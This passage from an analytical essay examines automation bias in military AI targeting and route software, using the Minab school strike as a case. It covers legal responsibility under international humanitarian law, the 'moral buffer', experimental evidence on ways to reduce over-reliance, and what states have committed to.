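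The evidence for over-reliance is a claim by officials cited by Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why staff expected this. If staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that the record was current, they made an omission error. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Palantir added a feature after the strike that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and that the feature has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the earlier version either lacked the check staff expected or performed it less well.

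CNN reported the opposite problem, in which commanders disregarded a correct warning from a machine rather than trusting one too much. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which is based on three unnamed people. They said that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform warned that old records needed checking, but commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly at the start of the war. Dislike of software was probably not the reason, since the commanders were relying on plenty of it.

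Both accounts could be true of different people. A junior officer might have assumed that any serious problem would appear on his screen, while his superiors were dismissing the warnings on theirs. It also isn't clear whether the platform with the alerts was Maven or another system that supplied it with data. The inquiry would be most useful if it established which officers saw an alert about this site, because the two accounts call for nearly opposite training.

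There was plenty of evidence that the site had become a school, but much of it was not stored where it was needed. Satellite images showed a wall between the school and the base by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main database. An officer looking at the target record in February 2026 could not see that note and so can't be blamed for ignoring it.

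NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the images were older than reported or somebody failed to recognise what was in them.

Checking the fixed targets might not have taken long. Suppose recent images were already on file and an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each one with the target's record. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 analysts. These figures are invented, but if they are roughly right, the shortage of time looks like a choice. According to CNN, the staff refreshed mobile and more threatening targets first. That order was reasonable, but it wasn't a good reason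 to bomb the sites they hadn't checked.

The Pentagon had also removed people whose job was to consider the risk to civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg reports that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and that nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Commanders had decided to keep the team out of planning. A review might not have caught the error, but people whose job was to map schools would have had a better chance than staff working through a list in minutes.

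On present evidence, the outdated record and the rush explain more of the Minab strike than automation bias does. Over-reliance on Maven probably made things worse, but that claim rests on officials whom only Bloomberg can question, and some of them may prefer to blame a product rather than a commander. Their accounts still deserve weight because they took part in the inquiry and also described failures that embarrass the Pentagon.

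Official findings are scarce. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon's report was nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold it until after the elections. ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions by 27 November.

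The delay may have affected later targeting decisions as well as public trust. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported in July that the military had never ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation had replaced it. Cohen's sources also said that Centcom had shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders who could have used the information were still choosing targets in Iran.

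## Who answers for a decision made on a wrong recommendation

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, requires people to judge whether a target is lawful, so an officer who approves a strike on bad advice from software has still made the decision. But he may not have committed a crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and an officer who honestly believed the software may have had neither. His state can still be responsible for the strike.

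### The duties of people who plan attacks

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the ICRC regards the rules on precautions and proportionality as customary law, which binds all states.

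"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A check that takes an hour may be feasible when the target is a warehouse on next week's list but impossible when it is a rocket launcher about to fire.

Officers may use software when they make these judgements. Zhou and Greipl write in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) that the software's outputs can inform human judgement but must not replace it. The ICRC adds that an officer who relies solely on one output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to have met his obligations.

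Lawyers judge an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. This protects an officer from being judged in hindsight, but an honest belief isn't enough if no reasonable commander would have shared it. The standard also depends partly on what commanders normally do. If most of them come to approve software recommendations in seconds, a court might see such quick approval as reasonable.

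Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision support may reduce proportionality to arithmetic. An accurate estimate of three civilian deaths does not settle whether three is too many for this target. A commander who approves the strike only because three is below a set limit has not made the judgement the law requires.

### When a mistake becomes a crime

Breaking these rules is not always a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires prosecutors to prove intent and knowledge (*mens rea*). ICC judges have generally held that merely being aware of a risk is not enough. A factual mistake is a defence if it means the accused lacked that intent or knowledge, and the statute doesn't explicitly require the mistake to be reasonable.

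Other courts have accepted a lower standard of fault. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National law can also punish lesser offences, such as neglect of duty. American and Israeli officers would usually answer to their own courts because neither country has joined the Rome Statute.

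Automation bias can make a conviction harder, because the more an officer trusts the software, the more honestly he can say that he thought the target was lawful. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the problem as a person relying on an algorithm while nobody has the *mens rea* the crime requires.

In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco distinguishes automation bias from complacency. Complacency will usually look like negligence, which is rarely enough for a war crime. An officer who followed the recommendation despite knowing of evidence against it is closer to recklessness, though he may still have sincerely believed the machine was right.

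### One officer and five versions of the facts

Suppose a major approves a strike on a building that his software lists as a weapons store. The building is a bakery, and the strike kills 11 people. A recent drone image of families queuing at the door is the evidence against the recommendation.

| What the major could see | Time and orders | Did he fail in his duty to verify? | Did he commit a war crime? |
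|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing against the recommendation, after the usual checks | An hour, free to refuse | Probably not | No |
| The image was one click away, and he didn't open it | An hour, free to refuse | Yes | Probably not under the Rome Statute |
| The image was one click away, and he didn't open it | 30 seconds, with rockets apparently about to leave the building | Probably not | No |
| The image was one click away, and he didn't open it | 30 seconds, because his commander wanted 100 approvals by evening and discouraged refusals | Probably, though his commander's failure is clearer | Probably not |
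| He saw the image and realised that the building was a bakery | Any amount of time, under orders to approve | Yes | Yes |

Criminal law is weakest in the second version, where the major shows automation bias. He didn't look at the evidence even though he had it and had time to, but he thought he was bombing weapons. A prosecutor would have a better case if the major had avoided the image because he suspected what it would show. Without proof of that suspicion, a charge of neglecting his duty under national military law is more realistic.

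The officer has the same 30 seconds in the third and fourth versions, but for different reasons. An officer whose troops are about to come under fire can't open every file. But if the decision about the building could have waited until the next day, his superiors chose to give him so little time, and they can hardly use that to show that checking wasn't feasible.

In the fifth version, having been ordered to approve would help him little. Under the Rome Statute, superior orders excuse a soldier only if he was legally obliged to obey, he didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order wasn't obviously unlawful. An order to bomb a building that he knows is only a bakery would almost certainly fail this test.

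### The commander above him

Command responsibility makes military commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control. Under the Rome Statute, it applies if a commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than actual knowledge, so it might seem to cover commanders who let their staff approve targets without reviewing them.

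Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the major honestly believed that the bakery was a weapons store, there is probably no crime for his commander to answer for. The software's wrong recommendation can't serve as that crime, because software is not a subordinate and can't commit one.

A commander who knew the truth is easier to convict. The Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through somebody else, even if that person is innocent. A colonel who knew that a building was a bakery and sent it to an unsuspecting major for approval as a target would be guilty on this basis.

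Responsibility is harder to judge when a commander knows only an error rate. Suppose a colonel tells his staff to approve a list of 100 buildings without checking them, knowing that each has a 10 per cent chance of being civilian. He can say of any one building that he thought it was probably a lawful target. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the list contains at least one civilian building is more than 99.99 per cent. It is unclear whether a court would ask what he believed about each building or what he knew about the whole list. The second question seems fairer, because his order covered the whole list. Officers' accounts of how Israel used Lavender raise the same problem.

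Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that decision support systems are opening an "accountability chasm". They want judges to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes, rather than adopt strict liability, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove a guilty mind. Extending command responsibility to the colonel would be reasonable, since he had the power to order checks. But judges would have to be careful about convicting people under a rule that didn't exist when they acted.

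Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) summarises three other proposals. Paola Gaeta would treat an autonomous weapon as an "unwitting intermediary" for a person who had enough control and foresaw the likely result. Luciano Floridi favours strict or risk-based liability shared among those who designed, deployed or supervised a system, provided they were aware of foreseeable harm. Gabriel Hallevy suggests that some systems could bear criminal liability themselves, much as companies do. Hallevy's proposal is the least convincing because a program, unlike a company, has no money to lose and no managers who can change its conduct.

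### What the state answers for

A 2022 study of autonomous weapons by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as separate frameworks. They are also separate for decision-support systems. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and a claimant doesn't usually have to prove that any one person had a guilty mind. If the state has broken the law, it must stop the violation and make reparation, for example by paying compensation.

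In the second version of the bakery strike, the state is responsible even if no court can convict the major, because its officer failed to make a feasible check. A state can also be responsible for failing to use knowledge that was spread across an organisation. Suppose that in the first version another department had already recorded the bakery in a database the major couldn't see. His own conduct was reasonable, but the state may still have broken the law if it could feasibly have connected the two databases. Much the same question arises with the Minab school, where an analyst had recorded changes.

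The state isn't liable for every wrong recommendation. If everybody made the feasible checks and the building still looked like a weapons store, many lawyers would find no violation of international humanitarian law. The families of the dead would then have no legal claim under that law, though the state could still choose to pay them.

State responsibility is also hard to enforce. Victims can seldom bring a claim themselves, international courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and the accused state often holds the evidence, as the United States does with the Pentagon's unreleased report on Minab.

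States can meet part of their duty before a war starts. Zhou and Greipl recommend legal reviews of all AI decision support used in decisions about the use of force, at least as a matter of policy. Reviewers of the major's software could have checked whether an officer would see the drone image before he approved the strike.

### The moral buffer

Officers may also feel less responsible than they legally are. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets users distance themselves from the harm they cause. It might do this by hiding the victims, making the task feel like a game, or seeming to have made the decision itself. One of her examples is a military mission-planning tool that had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature.

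Cummings argued mostly by analogy. She cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger. About 35 per cent refused when the stranger was in another room, compared with 70 per cent when he was close by. She also cited interviews in which 29 male computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But Milgram's participants were following a person's instructions, and the students weren't making decisions, so neither study tested whether software advice makes people more willing to do harm.

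*Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, a Pacific Standard article on work led by the psychologist Abraham Rutchick, notes that there was little direct evidence about distance either, partly because such an experiment is hard to design. The article reports that the results suggest people are less reluctant to kill another being when they are not physically present. This supports the idea that distance matters, but a rifle scope or a long-range gun creates distance without recommending anything.

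Two newer experiments tested responsibility more directly. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when an attack risked collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. An indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, rose in the morally difficult cases.

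Indirect measures like this can pick up changes that people don't report. One relies on people's tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found that this tendency was strongly related to the level of automation in an aircraft supervision task and to how much control people said they had. The cadets' two results are therefore hard to reconcile, although the moral difficulty of a case and the presence of an AI could have had different effects.

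In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 members of the public to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI determined whether six, four, two or one of them were available. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, all the actions led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure. People with one available action felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

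The drone result fits the moral buffer, but the participants may have been right to feel less responsible, since someone with only one available action has less control over the outcome and deserves less blame for it. To show a buffer, researchers would need to find that people feel less responsible even when they have as much control and information as before. The cadet experiment comes closer to this, since the cadets still decided whether to attack.

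Studies of drone crews count against a simple version of the theory. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a medical review, reports that drone operators suffer post-traumatic stress about as often as some combat troops, and that many feel guilt over remote killing. It describes the figures as varied; one large study of US Army operators found a rate of 8.2 per cent within 24 months. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, a study of Israeli operators, describes watching the battlefield through a screen as both detached and stressful.

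These crews are kilometres or even thousands of kilometres from their victims, but they often see them clearly. A staff officer who approves a row in a table may never see the building, let alone the people in it. Any buffer may therefore depend more on what the interface shows than on distance. Distress after a strike also doesn't show how responsible an operator felt when he fired.

Research on civilians offers some support. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave significantly less to the recipient. But they had chosen to involve it, so people who already wanted to give less may have been looking for an excuse. The finding may not apply to soldiers, who rarely choose whether their headquarters uses targeting software.

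There is moderate evidence that people report feeling less responsible when a machine takes part in a decision, but only weak evidence that this makes soldiers check less or kill more readily. Feeling less responsible does not change an officer's legal duty, which stays with him even if he believes the program made the decision.

### Rubber stamps and the incentive to agree

Zhou and Greipl describe the legal side of the rubber-stamp problem, in which someone launches an attack because a system recommended it, without assessing whether the attack is lawful. To do more than rubber-stamp a recommendation, the major would need time to examine it, access to the underlying evidence, and the practical freedom to refuse.

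Software that merges several analysts' judgements into one recommendation can deprive him of the evidence even if he has plenty of time. He can no longer question each analyst or see where their findings disagree. The ICRC points out that deciding whether to trust the system becomes harder as it takes over more of the analysts' roles.

People in this position seem strongly inclined to approve. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants rejected every available action in less than 2 per cent of decisions. That was sensible, because rejecting everything wouldn't have saved the drone. By contrast, a major who refuses a strike can save the people in the bakery, but only if the army treats refusal as a normal answer.

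The threat of blame can push a soldier towards approving the software's recommendation. In the earlier route example, a soldier who expected four times as much blame for wrongly overruling the software as for wrongly following it would overrule it only if he was more than 80 per cent sure it was wrong. If he expected equal blame for both mistakes, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. If he expected four times as much blame for wrongly following the software, it would fall to 20 per cent. That would be too cautious for many route decisions, but it may be about right for a strike on a building that could be full of civilians.

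Criminal law also gives an officer under pressure to approve a strike a reason not to look at the evidence. If the major opens the drone image, realises what it shows and still approves the strike, he commits a war crime, but if he never opens it, he has probably only neglected his duty. Prosecuting a few war crimes won't remove this incentive, but routinely disciplining officers who skip a feasible check could.

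Blame can also fall too heavily on the person who approved the recommendation. *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* (2022) refers to Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to an accident absorbs the blame for a system he barely controlled. The fourth major, who has 30 seconds to decide and a quota to meet, could easily become one. His signature is on the approval, but the decisions that left him no time may not be recorded anywhere.

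### Is there a responsibility gap?

The best-known form of the problem comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* recounts his example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft learns from experience and nobody fully controls it, so it seems unfair to blame its programmers or commander, and pointless to blame the machine. With decision support, a person approves the strike, so the argument applies only if that person had no real chance to judge the recommendation.

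Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, thinks the worry about an accountability gap is exaggerated. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, reports his view that an autonomous weapon's error is like a human soldier's honest mistake, for which nobody is criminally liable either. He would worry only if machines widened the gap that already exists for human mistakes. According to the reply, that gap shouldn't be treated as inevitable, and the human and machine cases probably can't be compared cleanly.

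Even with perfect data, the comparison depends on which figures are used. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes without software, of which 60 hit the wrong target and 6 of those are crimes. With software, 40 hit the wrong target and 1 of those is a crime. The number of wrong strikes for which nobody is criminally liable falls from 54 to 39, which is an improvement for civilians. But the share of wrong strikes for which somebody is liable also falls, from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent. And if the software is so fast that the army makes 5,000 strikes, with the same rates of errors and crimes, nobody will be criminally liable for 195 wrong strikes.

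*Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, reports no significant opposition to applying existing international law to military AI. The dispute is over whether that law still works when nobody can explain a system's recommendation.

According to an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, the law assumes that a commander can state the facts that made him think a target was military, but he can't do this if an opaque system produced the recommendation. Neither his lawyers nor a court can then examine the reasoning.

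This argument leaves out the option of refusing. A major who can't find facts to support a recommendation has good reason not to approve it, and his duty to verify already requires him to look for them. Commanders have also long relied on sources they couldn't fully question, such as informants whose names they didn't know. But they could often check an informant's report against separate evidence, which is harder when the software has already merged everything they might have used.

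Defenders of existing law are mostly right about duties. An officer has to verify the target whether or not he uses software, and his state answers for his failure. Critics are mostly right about criminal punishment and proof. Individuals often can't be held criminally liable when everyone involved honestly trusted a bad output. The same was true of honest mistakes before such software existed, but merged and opaque analysis gives more people an honest reason to be mistaken and leaves investigators less to examine. A record of what the software displayed, what the officer opened and how long he took would make proof much easier, and wouldn't require a new treaty.

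### When the victims are the unit's own soldiers

A badly chosen route raises different legal questions. The rules on precautions and proportionality protect civilians, and a commander doesn't owe them to his own troops. If a lieutenant follows his software down a mined road and loses four soldiers, he has not committed a war crime, however careless he was. War sometimes requires commanders to send soldiers into danger, so the deaths alone don't show that he did anything wrong.

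National military law applies instead. The army could discipline the lieutenant for ignoring a scout's warning, or his superiors for sending him out with an unsuitable tool. The Israeli army, for example, disciplined the commanders of the soldiers who followed Waze. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand.

Whether families can sue depends on the country. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* generally bars claims against the government for injuries arising from military service. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that some claims over soldiers' deaths in Iraq could go to trial, including those over deaths from roadside bombs in lightly armoured Land Rovers. A British family might therefore argue that the army was negligent in buying faulty route software, though courts are reluctant to second-guess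 decisions made in combat.

The moral buffer should be weaker in route selection, because the lieutenant travels with the convoy and will share the consequences. But the pressure to follow the software could be just as strong. If he overrules it and the convoy hits a bomb, he will have to explain to the soldiers' families why he left the recommended route.

Soldiers' deaths are also more likely to lead to a thorough inquiry, since the army knows the victims' names, has witnesses and needs to keep its troops' confidence. Civilians killed in a strike may have stronger protection under international law, but their deaths may still get a much less thorough investigation.

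## What reduces over-reliance and what it costs

A remedy for over-reliance should help people reject wrong advice without leading them to reject much more good advice. Many experiments report only that people followed a machine less often or spent longer checking it, and neither result shows that they made better decisions. The best-supported remedy is to make people think about a case before they see the machine's answer, but the evidence for it comes from civilians.

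Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong. The table uses invented figures to compare the mistakes its staff might make under four arrangements.

| What the staff see | Good advice refused | Wrong advice accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| An explanation that is equally persuasive when the advice is wrong | 45 | 80 | 125 |
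| A general warning that the system makes mistakes | 225 | 40 | 265 |
| An explanation that staff can check against other evidence | 90 | 20 | 110 |

The persuasive explanation lowers the total number of errors, but the staff accept 20 more wrong recommendations than they would with no explanation. The explanation therefore does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than 2.25 times as bad as refusing good advice. The warning prevents 20 wrong acceptances but causes 135 extra refusals of good advice, so it is worth giving only if a wrong acceptance is more than 6.75 times as bad. That could easily be true of a strike on a building that might be full of civilians, but it is less likely for a choice between two roads.

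Much of the evidence on remedies appears in the review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025). It covers 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, but only a handful of the experiments concerned defence. The most common measure was how often people agreed with wrong AI recommendations, which doesn't count the correct recommendations they rejected.

### Answering before the machine does

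In one of these experiments, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose substitute ingredients with an AI's help. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who received an explanation or a statement of the AI's uncertainty. When the suggestions were right, all the groups performed about equally well, so the improvement probably didn't come from general distrust of the AI.

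Participants found the extra steps demanding and preferred the simpler displays. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. An army can order its staff to use a display they dislike, but it can't easily stop a tired officer from entering a first answer without thinking, just to see the machine's answer.

Medical results are more mixed. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists in which seeing the AI's answer before giving their own improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy, but also made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. When doctors answered first, some stuck to their own view even when the AI disagreed, and others trusted it too much after it agreed with them. The cadets and civilians in the West Point aircraft task all answered first, so that study can't show whether answering first helped.

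The method is harder to apply when software proposes the target, because the officer would not otherwise have looked at the building. His staff could show him the images and reports without the software's label, mixed with those of ordinary buildings, and ask him what each one is. Adding one ordinary building for every proposed target would double the number he has to examine. He may have time for that with a list of fixed targets, but an air-defence crew with one minute to decide would not.

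### Explanations

An explanation helps people catch errors only if it looks less convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose a route planner recommends the northern road because it has had the fewest attacks this month. If the planner is missing last week's reports, this reason is just as persuasive as it would be with complete data, and a hesitant driver will be more likely to accept the recommendation whether it is right or wrong. But if a scout has just told the driver about three attacks on that road, he can see that the planner's reason is false.

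This may be why the agent's reasons helped so much in the Army's first RoboLeader experiment, where participants could compare them with messages from headquarters. A maze experiment with 731 people, which Romeo and Conti also cover, supports a similar idea. Explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions, such as when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. A proposed path through a maze is much easier to check than to find, because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall.

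Other explanations have been less useful. In a study of 92 radiologists, coloured maps showing where the AI had found signs of disease improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas, though the differences between the groups were not significant overall. In an experiment in which 1,403 people chose job candidates, explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect advice.

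According to Romeo and Conti, complex explanations add to the user's mental load, while very simple ones can hide the AI's uncertainty. They conclude that explanations alone are often not enough, which seems right.

### The Army's route displays

The US Army has also tried to make a machine's route choices easier to understand. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, tested two displays for crews directing robotic combat vehicles. The existing display showed only a connection between the vehicle and its destination, so the crew couldn't tell whether the vehicle would drive through a city's alleys or around the city. The new Transparent Route Planner drew the whole route. The Comparator Display showed how well a route scored on criteria such as mobility, signal quality and avoiding possible roadside bombs.

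Ten civilian employees of the Army laboratory took part. In the first test they drew the route they expected the vehicle to take, and the researchers measured the area between the drawn route and the real one. This error was 83 per cent smaller on average with the Transparent Route Planner. But the planner displayed the route that participants had to draw, so they were mostly copying it, and Perelman and colleagues accept that the remaining error came from the drawing. The test shows that the old display left out something the crew needed to know, but it can't show whether people would recognise a bad route when they saw it.

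In the second test, participants had to work out whether the vehicle had planned its route around ease of movement, electronic threats, physical threats such as bombs, or all threats. Nine of the ten participants did better with the Comparator Display, and scores improved by an average of 16 per cent, short of the programme's target of 25 per cent. Everyone did the 44 trials without the display first, then repeated them with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

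Both tests measured understanding, which may be necessary for catching errors but doesn't guarantee that people will catch them. Neither test involved choosing a route or rejecting a bad one.

The revised Comparator Display could also mislead its users because it scores each route relative to the best one on the screen. If the chance of hitting a bomb is 1 in 1,000 on one road and 2 in 1,000 on another, the gap looks the same as one between 1 in 10 and 2 in 10. An officer needs the actual risks to know whether the safer road is worth a long detour. Perelman and colleagues suggest that the planner's threat data could come from sources such as the Army's Tactical Ground Reporting system. If so, a road with few patrols could look safe because it generates few reports, even if the display is clear.

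### Confidence and uncertainty

An accurate confidence figure can help people decide when to rely on an aid. Suppose a route aid labels half of its recommendations 95 per cent and half 65 per cent, and the labels are correct. A soldier judging for himself picks the safer of two roads 75 per cent of the time in both groups. If he always follows the aid, he is right 80 per cent of the time. If he follows only the 95 per cent recommendations and decides the rest himself, he is right 85 per cent of the time.

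If the labels mean nothing and the aid is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, the same habit reduces his accuracy to 77.5 per cent, so he would do better to ignore the labels and always follow the aid. An enemy who moves bombs to the roads with high labels could make the labels misleading.

The few tests in the review are not encouraging. In Buçinca's experiment, showing people the AI's uncertainty did less to prevent reliance on wrong suggestions than making them answer before seeing its suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. Romeo and Conti also describe a study in which 160 students managed simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles. Feedback intended to match their trust to the system's accuracy did not help them recognise bad recommendations.

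### Training and warnings

Training people on a system's failures seems an obvious remedy, especially since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little training on false alarms. In their review, Romeo and Conti recommend sessions that show users both correct and incorrect outputs before they start work. They base this proposal on related findings and do not report any test of such a course.

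The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 people. Participants who saw an AI system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated the system. Explanations did not correct either first impression. Experts were especially sensitive to the order, and seeing the weaknesses first could leave them with lasting distrust.

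A general warning can cause aversion because it lowers trust in every output, even though only some are wrong. An officer who knows only that the system makes mistakes can't tell which recommendations to doubt. It would be more useful to warn him that the system has had no reports from the southern road since March. He could then distrust its advice about that road and still use the rest.

Instructors face a similar problem. They have to show many failures so that trainees can practise catching them, but a trainee who sees 10 failures in 20 examples may expect the real system to be wrong half the time. It would probably help to tell trainees the actual error rate and end the course with a long exercise in which failures are as rare as in real use.

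Teaching people the underlying task may do as much good as teaching them about AI. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with false AI advice about wounds. The researchers did not assign the training, so those who had it may have differed in other ways. But the result is consistent with the results of the aircraft task, in which the cadets' greater skill could explain their lower rate of bias.

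Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and their account of Tesla shows why a software update may be a poor substitute. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because its driver-assistance controls might not prevent misuse. It sent out an update that made alerts more prominent and eventually suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update included no training, and drivers could easily ignore its instructions. US regulators opened a new investigation four months later, and as of November 2024 Kahn and colleagues considered the update's effect unclear.

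### Ignoring flawless advice

Some people need encouragement to use a system at all. *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (U.S. Army, 2019) describes an online game that the Army's research laboratory ran with the University of California, Santa Barbara. The full paper appears to be *I can do better than your AI* (2019), by Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues.

In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with the other players or act against them, and they could open advice from an AI. One version always recommended the best move, while others were designed to make mistakes. Players went against the AI's advice in two-thirds of their decisions, however many errors it made. If there were only two possible moves, random choices would have gone against the advice half the time. The players must therefore have had their own strategies, which often conflicted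 with the advice.

People who rated themselves as more familiar with the game used the AI less and did significantly worse than those who claimed to know less. When the AI gave these self-described experts reasons for its suggestions, they became less aware of what was happening in the game and did not agree with the AI more often, so the explanations had no apparent benefit for them.

The least competent players were the most likely to say they trusted the AI, even though they ignored its suggestions. An army that surveys its staff about trust may therefore learn little about how they use the software.

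The participants were online players rather than soldiers, and losing a game is a minor consequence of ignoring advice. It is also unclear from the Army's article whether players could have known that the best version was flawless. If they couldn't, ignoring it lost them points but wasn't necessarily algorithm aversion. The study does show that improving an aid's accuracy won't help people who don't consult it.

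### A second source, more time and less automation

The ICRC recommends that users be able to check a system's output against another source. The closest test of this in the review involved 40 university students evaluating loans. Students who were given relevant information about lending alongside the AI's predictions relied less on the incorrect predictions.

A second source doesn't help much if it has the same errors as the first. At Minab, a second analyst who consulted the same outdated database would have repeated the mistake, but a recent satellite image could have exposed it.

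Using a second source takes time, and the extra time may itself reduce over-reliance. Romeo and Conti report an experiment with 40 people in which those with less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion stayed closer to it. More time to study the problem beforehand made people trust their own judgement more. These results show that time affected how much people relied on the AI, but an army would also need to know whether their decisions improved.

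The ICRC wants armed forces to preserve enough time for deliberation, and notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. But waiting can let a target escape or leave troops under fire.

Giving extra time only to the less certain decisions may cause less delay than slowing every decision. An officer with 100 targets and 200 minutes could give each target two minutes, or he could give one minute to each of the 80 that the software rates with the most confidence and six minutes to each of the other 20. The second approach depends on the software's confidence ratings being reliable. If the software didn't flag a record as old, it might put a school among the 80.

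There is even less evidence that lowering the level of automation helps. The Tomahawk designers left out the ranking of missiles as a precaution, but they had not shown that controllers would choose better without it. A medical system in the review showed 16 orthopaedists similar past cases instead of giving a diagnosis. Romeo and Conti say that this encouraged reflection, but more reflection does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

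Changing the level of automation can also introduce new errors, as the Patriot standby arrangement did before the loss of the F/A-18. Any such change needs rehearsal, which an army at war may not have time for.

### What states have promised

Governments have promised to address automation bias, but none of the three main commitments requires them to measure it. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

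This wording is broad enough to cover an officer who approves targets from a list. But a state could comply by giving that officer an hour's lecture, without checking whether he caught more errors afterwards.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing and for training in what a system can and can't do. However, it sets no limit on how often operators may accept wrong outputs. Because it covers weapons, it probably doesn't apply to separate planning software that produces a list of targets.

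The *Rolling text* (2025) of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), a draft dated 18 December, says that states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The May version had asked for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. The group removed "detect", the word that came closest to requiring measurement. The December text recommends testing weapons in realistic simulations but doesn't require states to test how often operators follow wrong outputs.

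The text also covers only weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. It excludes software that recommends a target for an officer to approve, although automation bias is a more direct danger there.

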